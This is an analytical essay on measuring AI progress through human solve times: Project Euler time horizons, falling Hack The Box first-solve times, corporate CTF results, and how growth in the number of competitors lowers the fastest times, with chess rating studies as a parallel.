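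Tokens are also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies count them differently, and models often spend many tokens double-checking easy answers. Suppose one problem needs 5,000 tokens and another, ten times as hard for people, needs 50,000. The exponent is 1. If the model adds 20,000 tokens of checking to both, the totals become 25,000 and 70,000, and the exponent falls to about 0.45.

Finally, the direction of the fit matters. An ordinary fitted line comes out too flat when the quantity on the horizontal axis is a noisy measure of what it stands for. Gowers's conjecture is about an underlying difficulty, and human time measures this only roughly. Fitting the line the other way round, to predict human time from tokens, pushes the error in the opposite direction. The resulting exponent equals *b* divided by R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

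| Model | *b* | 90% interval | R² | Exponent from the reversed fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.49–0.80 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.36–0.60 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61–1.03 | 0.53 | 1.54 |

The true exponent could lie anywhere between the two estimates, depending on how much of the scatter comes from the human times rather than the token counts. The intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty, because they account only for chance in which problems were in the set. The data don't support Gowers's conjecture, but they can't rule it out.

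### Failure at a constant rate

Holmes and Schmitt also tested a simple explanation of why AI systems fail more often on longer problems. Suppose that a system has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each unit of work, and that the human time *t* measures how much work a problem needs. The system succeeds only if it gets through every unit without such a mistake, so

```
p = q^t
```

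where *q* is its chance of getting through one unit. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with a half-life equal to the human time at which half the attempts succeed. On a graph of log *p* against *t*, the points should fall on a straight line that starts at 100%.

To check this, they sorted each model's problems by human time, split them into six equal groups and fitted a line to the groups' average success rates. The fit was good for most models. The median R² across 22 configurations was 0.92. GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of 4.07 hours, while GPT-5.1 had the worst fit, with an R² of 0.47.

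Each line is fitted to only six points, which makes a high R² easier to get. The fits also had to exclude groups in which a model solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm, and this can make a weak model's half-life look too long. Many Project Euler problems depend on one key idea, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of a steady risk of error over a long chain of steps.

The exponential and logistic curves give nearly the same predictions for problems that take people up to a few hours. For GPT-5.4, both predict about 80% success on a problem that takes people 1.35 hours. But on a problem that takes people 24 hours, the exponential curve predicts about 2% success and the logistic curve about 11%. Only three or four of the 50 problems had human times above the horizons of the best three models, so there is too little data to tell which curve is right. Predictions from a horizon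 about much longer problems therefore depend mainly on the choice of curve.

### Horizons on Project Euler

The longest horizon rose from 0.09 hours (about five minutes) for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.28 hours for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, a 47-fold increase in about 345 days.

Holmes and Schmitt fitted a line through the seven models that set a new record when they came out, and got a doubling time of about 75 days. With so few points, this estimate is uncertain. Using only the first and last models would give 62 days. The horizon of the first model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also poorly measured, since the model succeeded in just 15% of its attempts and the 90% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.15 hours. Horizons on Project Euler doubled faster than the 131 days METR found for software tasks, but METR's figure covers a longer period.

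The intervals for the best models are wide too. GPT-5.4's runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours, Claude Opus 4.6's from 1.8 to 9.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.8 to 5.0. They overlap so much that the order of the three is uncertain. The gap between these models and those of a year earlier is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

The program around a model can matter as much as the model. Grok 4 Fast had a horizon of 0.32 hours by itself and 1.73 hours inside a solving program that could break problems into parts and retry. At a doubling time of 75 days, that gain equals about six months of progress. But the two versions attempted different numbers of problems, so some of the difference may have other causes. Holmes and Schmitt left such programs out of their trend to avoid mixing improvements in the programs with improvements in the models.

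### How the choice of people stretches the ruler

All these horizons use the five fastest people on each problem. Holmes and Schmitt repeated the calculation with other numbers of people, from the single fastest to the fastest fifty:

| Baseline | Average human time (hours) | GPT-5.4 h50 (hours) | Claude Opus 4.6 h50 | Gemini 3.1 Pro h50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest person | 0.26 | 2.68 | 2.66 | 1.73 |
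| Fastest 3 | 0.35 | 3.50 | 3.06 | 2.16 |
| Fastest 5 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.38 | 2.57 |
| Fastest 10 | 0.62 | 7.16 | 4.30 | 4.03 |
| Fastest 20 | 1.05 | 17.93 | 8.41 | 9.16 |
| Fastest 50 | 3.25 | 107.12 | 37.50 | 44.90 |

GPT-5.4's horizon is less than three hours in the first row and more than four days in the last. The model's answers are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the human times assigned to the problems.

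Horizons lengthen partly because slower people take longer. If every problem's human time doubled, every horizon would double. Average human times rise 12.5-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, which would take GPT-5.4's horizon from 2.7 hours to about 34 hours, but it rises to 107 hours.

The rest comes from the scale stretching more for hard problems than for easy ones. Fifty people may finish an easy problem soon after its release, while the fiftieth person to finish a hard one may do so days after the first, partly because many people started late. The drop in GPT-5.4's exponent *b*, from 0.67 with the fastest person to 0.47 with the fastest fifty, roughly suggests the size of this effect: a problem that takes the fastest person ten times as long as another takes the fastest fifty about 26 times as long. Horizons for the best models are among the hardest problems, where the scale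 stretches most. Allowing for this raises the predicted horizon from 34 hours to about 89, most of the way to 107.

Growth rates change much less. Holmes and Schmitt give a doubling time only for the fastest-five baseline, but the same reasoning gives roughly 78 days for the fastest person and 55 for the fastest fifty. Progress is fast on any of these baselines, but projecting the trend a year ahead would give very different results with a doubling time of 55 days than with one of 78.

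The ranking of models is partly stable. GPT-5.4 comes first in every row, though its lead in the first row is under 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro up to the fastest ten people and behind it from the fastest twenty onwards. These two change places because including slower people changes which problems count as hard, as well as stretching the scale, which could not reorder them by itself.

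The horizon in hours depends on the choice of human baseline, so it means little without that baseline. Holmes and Schmitt suggest treating their figures as lower bounds, since a typical strong solver would take longer than the fastest five. This assumes that at least five capable people started each problem promptly and worked without a break.

The choice of people also complicates comparisons between test sets. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and 3.4 hours on Project Euler. This gap is not good evidence that the model is better at software than at mathematics, because METR times a handful of hired professionals, while the Project Euler baseline uses the five fastest people out of everyone who tried. With a baseline somewhere between the fastest twenty and the fastest fifty, Opus 4.6 would also have a horizon of 12 hours on Project Euler.

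### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

The mathematician Daniel Litt has objected that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. People can spend a long time on a problem for different reasons. A calculation by hand may take a day because it is long, even if it needs no ideas, while a short proof may take a day because the one idea it needs is hard to find. A computer can do the calculation almost instantly, but its speed may not help with the proof. If so, choosing a different human baseline won't make the measure reliable, because two problems that take people the same number of hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

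In METR's own results, GPT-5 has a horizon of just over two hours, so it should succeed around half the time on tasks of about that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore mostly an average of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and how long a task takes people doesn't show which kind it is.

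Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with human solve time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

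The reply to Litt is that the method needs human time to predict AI difficulty only on average, within one kind of problem. Human time does this fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time was a good guide to difficulty across METR's tasks as a whole, despite the flat stretch, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. On Project Euler, most models' success rates fell steadily as human times rose. A difficulty rating calculated from the AI results themselves can fit the data more closely, but its units mean nothing to someone who wants to know what a system can do.

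This reply is convincing for comparisons within one set of problems, such as GPT-5.4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro on Project Euler, but it doesn't make an hour of human work the same unit across different kinds of tasks. METR itself expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of economically valuable work.

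## Falling first-solve times on Hack The Box

Time horizons use human solve times as a fixed standard, but the fastest human times on Hack The Box have been falling for years. *The Death of the CTF*, a white paper, is the fullest attempt to attribute this fall to AI. Jacob Krell, who works in offensive security (testing defences by attacking them) and develops AI systems, wrote it. The security company Suzu Labs first published it, and Security Boulevard carried it in March 2026.

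Suzu Labs has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Krell argues that periodic penetration tests will lose value as AI speeds up attackers, and that the industry should move to continuous work. Suzu Labs' *Securing the AI Frontier* (2026), an announcement of four industry awards, calls periodic tests "no longer sufficient" and promotes the company's continuous service. Pulse 2.0's *Suzu Labs* reports that the company also markets a "Hacker in the Loop" model, in which human experts work with AI, and Krell uses the same phrase for the competitor of the future. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Krell prints enough of them for readers to check much of the argument.

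### The trend line

Krell collected first-solve times for 423 machines that Hack The Box released between March 2017 and October 2025. The company labelled 124 of them Easy, 143 Medium, 98 Hard and 58 Insane. Each machine has one time for the user flag (initial access) and one for the root flag (full control), both in minutes from release. The first person to capture the user flag is often not the first to capture the root flag.

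The times come from the public write-ups of a hacker known as 0xdf. In *About Me*, 0xdf mentions working at Hack The Box since January 2021 and testing machines before their release, so the source is well informed.

Krell fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the times:

```
log(first-solve time) = a + b × (release date in years)
```

The slope *b* for full control means that first-solve times fell by 16.5% a year, a rate that halves them in just under four years. Times for initial access fell by 16.0% a year. Neither trend is plausibly due to chance (the p-value for full control is 1.7 × 10⁻¹³). Krell gives no margin of error, but the R² and the number of machines imply a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 20% a year for full control.

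The release date explains only 12% of the variation in the logarithms of the times (R² = 0.12). This is unsurprising, because the line doesn't account for difficulty. Before ChatGPT, the median Insane machine took the fastest competitor about 17 times as long as the median Easy one. The low R² means that the release date is a poor predictor of any one machine's first-solve time, but it isn't evidence against the trend.

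If difficulty is ignored, changes in the mix of machines also affect the slope. Machines rated Insane fell from 15% of releases before ChatGPT to 11% afterwards, while those rated Easy rose from 28% to 31%. If every tier had kept its old median, the change in mix would still have lowered the typical time by about 10%. Krell reports a downward slope within every tier, so the mix can explain only part of the fall.

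### Before and after ChatGPT

Krell then split the machines at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which put 286 in the earlier period and 137 in the later one. These are the median first-solve times for full control:

| Tier | Change in median | Minutes before | Minutes after | Machines before | Machines after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −47% | 54.8 | 28.9 | 81 | 43 | 0.0001 |
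| Medium | −32% | 106.0 | 72.5 | 96 | 47 | 0.0011 |
| Hard | −27% | 261.1 | 191.1 | 66 | 32 | 0.0279 |
| Insane | −67% | 926.6 | 302.5 | 43 | 15 | 0.0350 |

The p-values come from Mann-Whitney tests, which rank all the times in a tier together and check whether those from the later period tend to rank lower. Krell used the one-sided version, which tests only for a fall. The two-sided version would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.06 for Hard and 0.07 for Insane, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Running four tests also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. The standard correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which Hard and Insane miss even with one-sided tests. The evidence for a fall between the two periods is therefore strong for Easy and Medium machines and suggestive for the others.

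The median first-solve time for initial access fell by 41% at Easy and 28% at Medium. It rose by 4% at Hard and fell by 22% at Insane, but neither of these last two changes was statistically significant.

An earlier version of the analysis had a third period for AI agents, which can carry out many steps by themselves. Krell merged it into the second because it contained only 17 Hard machines and five Insane ones. This was sensible, but the comparison can no longer separate the chatbots of 2023 from the agents of 2025. It therefore cannot test the part about agents in the abstract, where Krell still places the sharpest falls after the arrival of both.

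### Ruling out the other causes

Krell acknowledges that a first-solve time doesn't show how anyone solved the machine. He infers by elimination that AI is behind the falling times, after considering a growing community, published write-ups and better tools as other causes.

First-solve times fell by 47% on Easy machines, 32% on Medium, 27% on Hard and 67% on Insane. The fall shrinks with difficulty until the Insane tier, which contradicts his claim that it grows as machines get harder. He uses that claim to argue against a larger community as the cause, since he thinks a larger community would speed up every tier about equally.

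The 67% fall for Insane machines is also uncertain. Only 15 Insane machines came out after ChatGPT, so the later median is the eighth-fastest time. Krell's figures for the two stages of a solve also cast doubt on the 67%. The median time to initial access fell by only 22%, and the median time from initial access to full control fell by only 39%. The medians of two stages need not add up to the median of the whole, particularly when a few machines take days, but such a large mismatch suggests that the times vary too much for 15 machines to give a reliable estimate.

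How much extra competitors lower the fastest time depends on how widely solve times vary and on how many of the newcomers can solve an Insane machine at all, so even the premise is doubtful. The community certainly grew. Paladin Capital Group, an investor, reported 500,000 members in less than four years. A Hack The Box press release (2023) gave more than 2 million, and the company's 2026 research brief gives more than 4.3 million. Many members never race for a new machine, so the number of players in the seasonal league is a closer measure. Hack The Box counted 5,976 players in the first season, in 2023, and said the sixth had more than an NBA stadium can hold. That suggests the field at least tripled, with all the growth after ChatGPT's release.

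Krell reasons that write-ups help people recognise familiar weaknesses, so they should mostly speed up initial access. Yet the time from initial access to full control fell by 27% at Easy, 35% at Medium, 41% at Hard and 39% at Insane. This is better evidence than the pattern across tiers, because that time fell more than the time to initial access in three of the four tiers. But at Easy, which has some of the best data, the time to initial access fell more, by 41%.

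The figures for the later stage also have a selection problem. Krell subtracted the first-solve time for the first stage from the first-solve time for full control, and dropped 37 machines where the result was zero or negative. This can happen when someone gets full control without passing through the usual first stage. The 25 dropped machines in the Easy, Medium and Hard tiers all date from before ChatGPT. They had the shortest gaps, so leaving them out raises the earlier medians and exaggerates the falls. Krell gives no significance tests for this comparison. It is also unclear why write-ups would help only with getting in, since they also explain how to get full control.

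Krell also found a difference between Windows and Linux machines that write-ups could explain as well as AI could. At Medium difficulty, first-solve times fell by 61% on Windows machines and 12% on Linux machines. Krell suggests that attacks on Windows systems are better documented and more repeatable, which suits AI, but this would equally help a person who had read the documentation. The difference is also inconsistent, since at Easy difficulty times fell more on Linux machines (36%) than on Windows machines (22%).

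Krell thinks that better conventional tools explain the gradual decline in first-solve times before ChatGPT, but not an acceleration afterwards. Because times had already been falling for more than five years without chatbots, the case for AI depends on showing that they began to fall faster.

A more general weakness is that Krell tests each rival cause by asking whether it could produce the whole pattern alone, when several could have acted together. He also doesn't hold AI to the same standard. He cites Cybench, a 2024 test in which strong models solved professional-level tasks comparable to ones humans solved in 11 minutes. Models at that level might well help people solve Easy machines faster. It is harder to see why they would have helped most with machines that took the best hackers 15 hours, although a person can get useful help from a model that could not solve the machine alone.

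Krell adds that AI itself speeds up the writing of tools and write-ups, so treating them as separate causes understates AI's total effect. That may be true of recent years, but it can't apply to tools and write-ups from before 2022. The argument also makes the theory hard to test, because evidence for a rival cause then counts as evidence for AI too.

### A step or a slope?

A comparison of two periods cannot show an acceleration by itself. If times had fallen smoothly from 2017 to 2025, with nothing special happening in 2022, the later median would still be lower than the earlier one. The middle of the earlier period is around January 2020 and the middle of the later one around May 2024, about 4.3 years apart. A steady decline of 16.5% a year over that time gives

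```
1 − 0.835^4.3 ≈ 0.54
```

A smooth trend alone therefore predicts a fall of about 54% between the two periods. Times for Easy, Medium and Hard machines fell by less, and only times for Insane machines fell by more. For initial access, the same calculation predicts a fall of 53%, and times fell by less in every tier.

At the opposite extreme, times could have been flat until ChatGPT came out, dropped once and then stayed flat. A straight line fitted to those times would still slope downwards. If machines were released at an even pace, the drop would have to be nearly 70% to produce a slope of 16.5% a year. A trend that became steeper after 2022 would also leave a gap of more than 54% between the periods.

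The actual falls average about 42% across the four tiers, calculated on the log scale and weighted by the number of machines. Adding the effect of the changing mix raises this to about 48%. The medians therefore show no step or acceleration at the end of 2022. Krell judges the later trend to be "visibly steeper" from a scatter plot.

This check is rough because each tier has its own slope. If a tier's times had been falling slowly before ChatGPT, the decline could have sped up afterwards and still come to less than 54%. The fitted line also follows average log times, while the table gives medians. A proper test would need the date, tier and time of every machine. It would use a segmented regression that gives each tier its own starting level and trend, and estimates any jump or change of slope at a date chosen in advance. Repeating the analysis at dates when nothing happened would show how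 often such breaks appear by chance.

Even a clear break in solve times would be hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because Hack The Box changed its contest three months after ChatGPT's release. In *Introducing Hack The Box Seasons*, 0xdf (2023) announced a league starting on 4 March 2023. The older ranking rewarded the total number of machines and challenges a member had completed, which favoured long-standing members. In the new league, everyone started from zero and could earn season points for a machine only in its first week. The league also offered bonuses for first blood and prizes for the top five. Players with free accounts also got their own copy of each new machine for the first few days.

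This gave good hackers more reason to start as soon as a machine was released. Krell does not list the league as an alternative cause. Hack The Box was releasing about one machine a week, so only a dozen or so came out between ChatGPT and the league, spread over four tiers. That is too few for any statistical model to separate the effects of the two events.

Technical changes to the site can also affect first-solve times. In January 2026, after Krell's data end, the company eliminated the wait for new machines to start up for all users. Hack The Box's *Dedispawn for all!* (2026) calls this "a huge boon" for people hunting first bloods. A few minutes matter on Easy machines, where the median time to initial access fell by about nine minutes in total.

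Results from Carnegie Mellon's competition for learners suggest that any sudden change came later. Kearns and colleagues found that the median first-solve time on its hard challenges was around 40 minutes in both 2024 and 2025, then fell to five minutes in 2026. The share of the field solving hard challenges roughly tripled that year, from 5–7% to above 18%. The organisers write new challenges each year, so easier ones could have contributed to both changes. But if AI did cause the sudden change and Hack The Box followed the same course, the largest effect would have come after October 2025 and would not appear in Krell's data.

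### Three years of a corporate competition

Hack The Box's yearly contest for company security teams extends into 2026, when the edition was named Project Nightfall. The company called the contest the Business CTF until 2024 and has since called it the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. The contest's median solve times roughly halved in two years. These medians cover every recorded solve, so they describe the field much better than first-solve times do.

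| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in May | 18–22 | 23–27 | 15–20 |
| First day | Saturday | Friday | Friday |
| Median solve, hours from the start | 26.1 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Hack The Box warned that the challenges, the competitors and their tools all changed together. That warning also applies to the full completions, and the size of the board changed too. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* says the median "tells you when useful work happened rather than how skilled anyone became".

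Another possible cause of the fall is the day of the week the contest opened. Solve times are measured from the start of the event, whether or not a team is working. CTFtime, a calendar of hacking competitions, lists the 2024 contest as opening at 13:00 UTC on a Saturday, so the median solve came on Sunday afternoon. The 2025 contest opened on a Friday, going by the dates in Noni (2025), *Hack The Box invites all corporate teams to benchmark their skills*, so many people competing for their employer could start during working hours. This may explain some of the 37% fall between 2024 and 2025. It can't explain the further 15% fall in 2026, when the contest again opened on a Friday.

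The median also depends on how many challenges teams solve. Hack The Box's *HTB Business CTF 2024* (2024) reports that 943 teams submitted 9,413 flags. That is about ten per team in a competition with 58 challenges. If more teams join, solve a few easy challenges on the first day and then stop, the median moves earlier even though nobody works faster.

The rise in full completions, from two teams to 15, is harder to explain in this way. Teams that stop early don't add to it, and the number of teams, which the company advertised as over 1,000 for 2026, does not seem to have grown nearly enough. But teams had a day longer to finish in 2026 than in 2024. The board may also have been smaller. Hack The Box (2026) said the increase happened "even as the board expanded", but the categories on its page for the 2026 event add up to 54 challenges, four fewer than in 2024. The final board may have differed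 from the advertised one.

AI agents were most common among the best teams in 2026. Seventeen of the top 25 teams (68%) had registered an agent account, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%). Outside the top 100, 21 teams had registered one, or about 2% if the field was around 1,000 teams.

This pattern is consistent with agents helping teams win, but also with strong teams adopting new tools sooner. Hack The Box says its findings do not establish that AI made teams perform better. The agents themselves scored just 4.6% of all points, and only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active.

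These counts miss other AI use, though, because the 2026 rules also allowed people to use AI for tasks such as writing scripts and suggesting hypotheses. The rules put autonomous solving outside the event's scope, and a team caught relying on it could lose its prize, so teams had a reason not to declare everything.

Hack The Box sees AI as a leading accelerator, partly because of its November 2025 contest between human-only and AI teams. It also concludes that human expertise is becoming more valuable. Both conclusions suit its business, since it sells training for people and testing for AI agents. The three-year series of first-solve times doesn't support either conclusion on its own.

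First-solve times show that the fastest hackers on Hack The Box now take control of new machines much sooner than the fastest did in 2017. In the corporate contests, recorded solves also became earlier between 2024 and 2026, and more teams solved every challenge. AI could account for a large part of the recent change or for very little of it. Narrowing that range would require information that neither series provides about who competed, how hard the challenges were and which tools people used.

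## How more competitors make the fastest time fall

The participation effect follows from probability. The fastest of 400 people will usually be faster than the fastest of 100, just as the tallest of 400 is usually taller than the tallest of 100. How much faster depends on how widely solve times vary.

### The fastest of N

Suppose *N* people work independently, and let *F(t)* be the chance that any one of them solves the problem within *t* minutes. The fastest time is above *t* only if all *N* people take longer than *t*:

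```
P(fastest time > t) = (1 − F(t))^N
```

Setting this probability to one half gives the median fastest time, at which *F(t)* = 1 − 0.5^(1/N). With 100 people, *F(t)* is 0.0069, so any given person has about a 0.7% chance of beating the median fastest time. With 400 people, that chance falls to 0.17%.

Turning these percentages into minutes requires a shape for *F*. A simple choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the solve times follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Then

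```
median fastest time = exp(μ + σz)
```

where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction 1 − 0.5^(1/N) below it. It is −2.46 for 100 people and −2.92 for 400.

Suppose a problem has a median solve time of 300 minutes. If *σ* is 1, about two thirds of people take between 110 and 815 minutes. If *σ* is 2, the same share take between 41 minutes and 37 hours.

| Spread (*σ*) | Fastest of 100 | Fastest of 400 | Fall |
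|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.6 minutes | 69.6 minutes | 21% |
| 1 | 25.6 minutes | 16.1 minutes | 37% |
| 2 | 2.2 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 60% |

The last row also shows a limit of the model. Nobody reads and solves a five-hour problem in 52 seconds, so a spread that wide can't hold for the fastest times. Reading and typing take some minimum time, and as the winners get close to it, adding competitors lowers the fastest time by less.

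In the earlier example, growing from 300 to 500 people cut the fastest time by 40% because we assumed a constant chance of finishing in any minute, which makes very fast solves common. If times are lognormal, the same growth cuts the fastest time by 15% when *σ* is 1 and by 27% when *σ* is 2.

*Participation Rates and Maximal Performance* (Charness and Gerchak, 1996) showed that for several common distributions, the expected best result rises roughly with the logarithm of the group's size. For a bell curve, a tenfold increase in size improves the expected best result by about 0.7 standard deviations. By this rule of thumb, when solve times have *σ* = 1, ten times as many people halve the fastest time.

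Contests can grow quickly enough for this to matter. Mirzayanov (2016) reported in *Statistics 2015* that Codeforces was growing by 20–50% a year. By the rule of thumb, that growth would lower the fastest time by 5–12% a year if *σ* is 1, and by 10–22% if *σ* is 2. First-solve times on Hack The Box fell by 16.5% a year, so rising participation could account for a good part of that trend, or all of it if the number of competitors grew fast and solve times were widely spread.

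The fastest time also depends on luck. With 100 people and *σ* = 1, it has only a 50% chance of falling between 19 and 33 minutes. One problem's first-solve time is therefore very weak evidence of whether the field has grown or improved.

### Why hard problems can speed up more

The percentage fall in the fastest time depends on *σ* and *N* but not on the typical time. If solve times vary more on hard problems than on easy ones, the same growth in the number of competitors will cut the fastest times on hard problems by a larger percentage. Krell's argument that a larger community would shorten the fastest times on every tier of Hack The Box machines about equally therefore does not hold in general.

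In Project Euler's records, the fastest fifty solvers fall further behind the fastest person on harder problems. This suggests that the spread in solving times grows with difficulty, though late starts explain some of the increase.

The fastest time can fall more on a hard problem than on an easy one, even if their solving times have the same spread, because fewer people can solve the hard problem at all. Suppose only one person in ten can solve it. When the field grows from 100 to 400, the number of people who can solve it grows from 10 to 40. With *σ* = 1, the fastest time then falls by 46%, compared with 37% for a problem that everyone can solve.

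This assumes that newcomers are as capable as existing competitors. If they are all beginners, the number of contenders for the hard problem stays at 10, and its fastest time doesn't fall. So higher participation could cause either a larger or a smaller fall on the hardest problems.

### Advent of Code's hundredth place

The *k*-th fastest time is roughly the time that a fraction *k/N* of the field beats. The hundredth-fastest time among 100,000 people is the cutoff for the fastest 0.1%, and so is the two-hundredth-fastest among 200,000. The hundredth-fastest time depends much less on luck than the fastest time does. With *σ* = 1, it usually falls within a few percent of its expected value.

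Advent of Code's leaderboards allow an estimate of the participation effect without assuming a particular distribution of finishing times. If the field doubles and the newcomers are like the existing competitors, whoever used to come fiftieth will come about hundredth. On one day-10 board, the fiftieth person finished both parts in 6 minutes 50 seconds and the hundredth in 8 minutes 6 seconds, so doubling the field would have cut the hundredth-place time by about 16%. A field five times as large would have cut it by 28%, to the old twentieth-place time of 5 minutes 48 seconds.

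The number of Advent of Code participants grew about fivefold between 2017 and 2023. The Advent of Code statistics for 2023 count 344,315 users who solved at least the first part of day 1, and those for 2024 count 290,785. For earlier years, the scale of the site's charts gives an estimate for the busiest day. On the Advent of Code chart for 2017, each star stands for up to 1,824 users, and the longest bar represents about 38 times that number, or roughly 69,000 users. *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, a post on the discussion site The Motte, counts the days, excluding day 25, on which the leaderboard filled within ten minutes.

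| Year | Users on the busiest day | Days with the hundredth place in under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 134,000 | not counted |
| 2016 | 40,000 | not counted |
| 2017 | 69,000 | 8 |
| 2018 | 103,000 | 2 |
| 2019 | 132,000 | 2 |
| 2020 | 202,000 | 10 |
| 2021 | 260,000 | 8 |
| 2022 | 304,000 | 8 |
| 2023 | 344,000 | 6 |
| 2024 | 291,000 | 13 |

These user counts include people who solved the puzzles months or years later. The overcount is largest for 2015. Wikipedia's article on Advent of Code gives 52,000 participants by the end of that year. The 2024 count also kept rising after the event. An Advent of Code chart from July 2025 implies about 258,000 users on its busiest day.

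There were eight fast days in 2017 and six in 2023, although fivefold growth in the number of competitors should have made them more common. Either the puzzles got harder or most of the newcomers weren't trying to finish quickly.

Growth in total users is too small to explain the jump from two fast days in 2019 to ten in 2020. Having about 1.5 times as many users would have cut the hundredth-place time by roughly a tenth. A cut that size brings a day's time under ten minutes only if it would otherwise have been under about eleven, and it is unlikely that one year had eight such days. roald87 (2022), who plotted the top-hundred times for each year, wondered whether 2020 had been easy or had attracted more fast solvers. After seeing both very fast times and some very tricky puzzles in 2021, roald87 concluded that 2020 had been relatively easy.

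More competitors can't explain the change in 2024, because the number of users fell by 16% while the number of fast days more than doubled. Some of that fall may be due to late solvers having had an extra year to finish the 2023 puzzles, but even a constant number of users wouldn't explain faster times. Other possible explanations are easier puzzles, better competitors and AI tools. The Motte post's author thought the 2024 puzzles felt much easier.

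### Who is really competing

The *N* in the formula is the effective number of competitors, not the number of registered users. Effective competitors are those who can solve the problem, are awake when it comes out and are trying to be fast.

On the first day of Advent of Code in 2015, the leaderboard for the second part took 186 minutes to fill, according to jvanelteren (2023), even though the puzzle involves little more than counting brackets. On the first day of the 2021 event, a hundred people earned the first star within 65 seconds. Few people knew about the site on the night it opened in 2015, though many have solved that first puzzle since.

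Estimates of the effective number can vary widely depending on the method. Total users grew about 1.5-fold from 2019 to 2020, but jvanelteren counts 4,110 people who finished every puzzle of 2019 and 14,198 who finished every puzzle of 2020, a 3.5-fold increase. If the number of fast solvers grew as much as the number of finishers, the hundredth-place time should have fallen by about 25% instead of 10%, and participation would explain much more of the jump in fast days that year.

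The release time also excludes people. Stanley describes getting up for the 5 a.m. release in Britain, finishing 158th and 139th on the two parts of a puzzle, and scoring nothing. Few people will do that for 25 days. A more convenient release time, a prize or a new league like Hack The Box's would each increase the effective number of competitors without adding any users.

Competitors aren't fully independent either. Team-mates who share their work count as little more than one competitor. Learning from the same tutorials has a milder effect, because people who did so tend to find the same problems easy. If half the variance in log solve times comes from factors everyone shares, increasing the field from 100 to 400 people cuts the fastest time by about 28% instead of 37% (with *σ* = 1).

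The first-solve time depends heavily on whether a few strong players compete. On the day-10 board, the second-fastest person finished in 3 minutes 54 seconds and the tenth in 5 minutes 21 seconds. If the nine fastest people had not competed, the winning time would have been at least 37% longer, while the hundredth-place time would have risen by only a few seconds.

There are signs that strong players left in 2024. In Heijmans's yearly user survey, a growing share of respondents say they aren't interested in the global leaderboard, and in 2024 many gave the rise of AI tools as a reason. Only one of the Advent of Code top twenty for 2023 was in the top twenty in late December 2024. The other nineteen may have stopped racing, or raced as well as ever and lost to faster accounts. If they did stop, whatever made the times faster in 2024 must have had a larger effect than the times suggest.

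### The same argument in chess

Researchers have argued about the size of this effect for decades, using chess ratings instead of solve times. Far more men than women play competitive chess, and the best men have higher ratings than the best women. Charness and Gerchak found that their rule closely predicted the actual differences between the sexes and between countries.

In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009) compared the hundred best German male players with the hundred best German female players. They fitted a single bell curve to all the ratings, then calculated how good the best, second-best and so on should be in groups as large as the male and female playing populations. The difference in the number of players predicted 96% of the observed rating gap.

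Several replies attack the arithmetic. Spillner (2019), in *(Why) are men better chess players than women?*, summarises an analysis by Bruno Wiesend, who argues that the study's approximations don't hold under the conditions in which it used them. The objection is easy to check. Molas (2023), in *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess*, gives the formula for the expected *k*-th best of *n* players:

```
E(k, n) ≈ μ + 1.25σ + 0.287σ · n!/((n − k)! n^k) · (log n − H(k − 1))
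```

Here *H(k − 1)* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(k − 1). For the hundredth-best players in groups of 100,000 and 10,000, the formula gives a gap of 1.03 standard deviations. Molas compares the formula with a standard approximation by Blom, which gives 0.76. At that rank, the formula overestimates how much of the gap comes from group size by about a third, but the error is much smaller at most higher ranks.

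In his 2010 reply, Michael Knapp avoided assuming a bell curve by working out where women would rank in a combined list if their places were random. He found that the difference in numbers between men and women explained only about two thirds of the gap. Smerdon, in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*, objects that ranks lose information, because a 70-point lead over the next player counts the same as a one-point lead. Chassy (2023), in *Gender Differences*, applied Knapp's method to 140,367 active players worldwide and got 73%.

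Researchers can resample the real ratings instead of choosing a curve. In *What gender gap in chess?*, Ma (2020) pooled the ratings of 17,899 Indian men and 1,165 Indian women and split the pool at random into groups of those sizes 100,000 times. Ma then compared the gaps between the groups' top players with the real gap of 167 points. When chess24 extended this kind of test to twenty national federations, only India and Hungary were close to parity.

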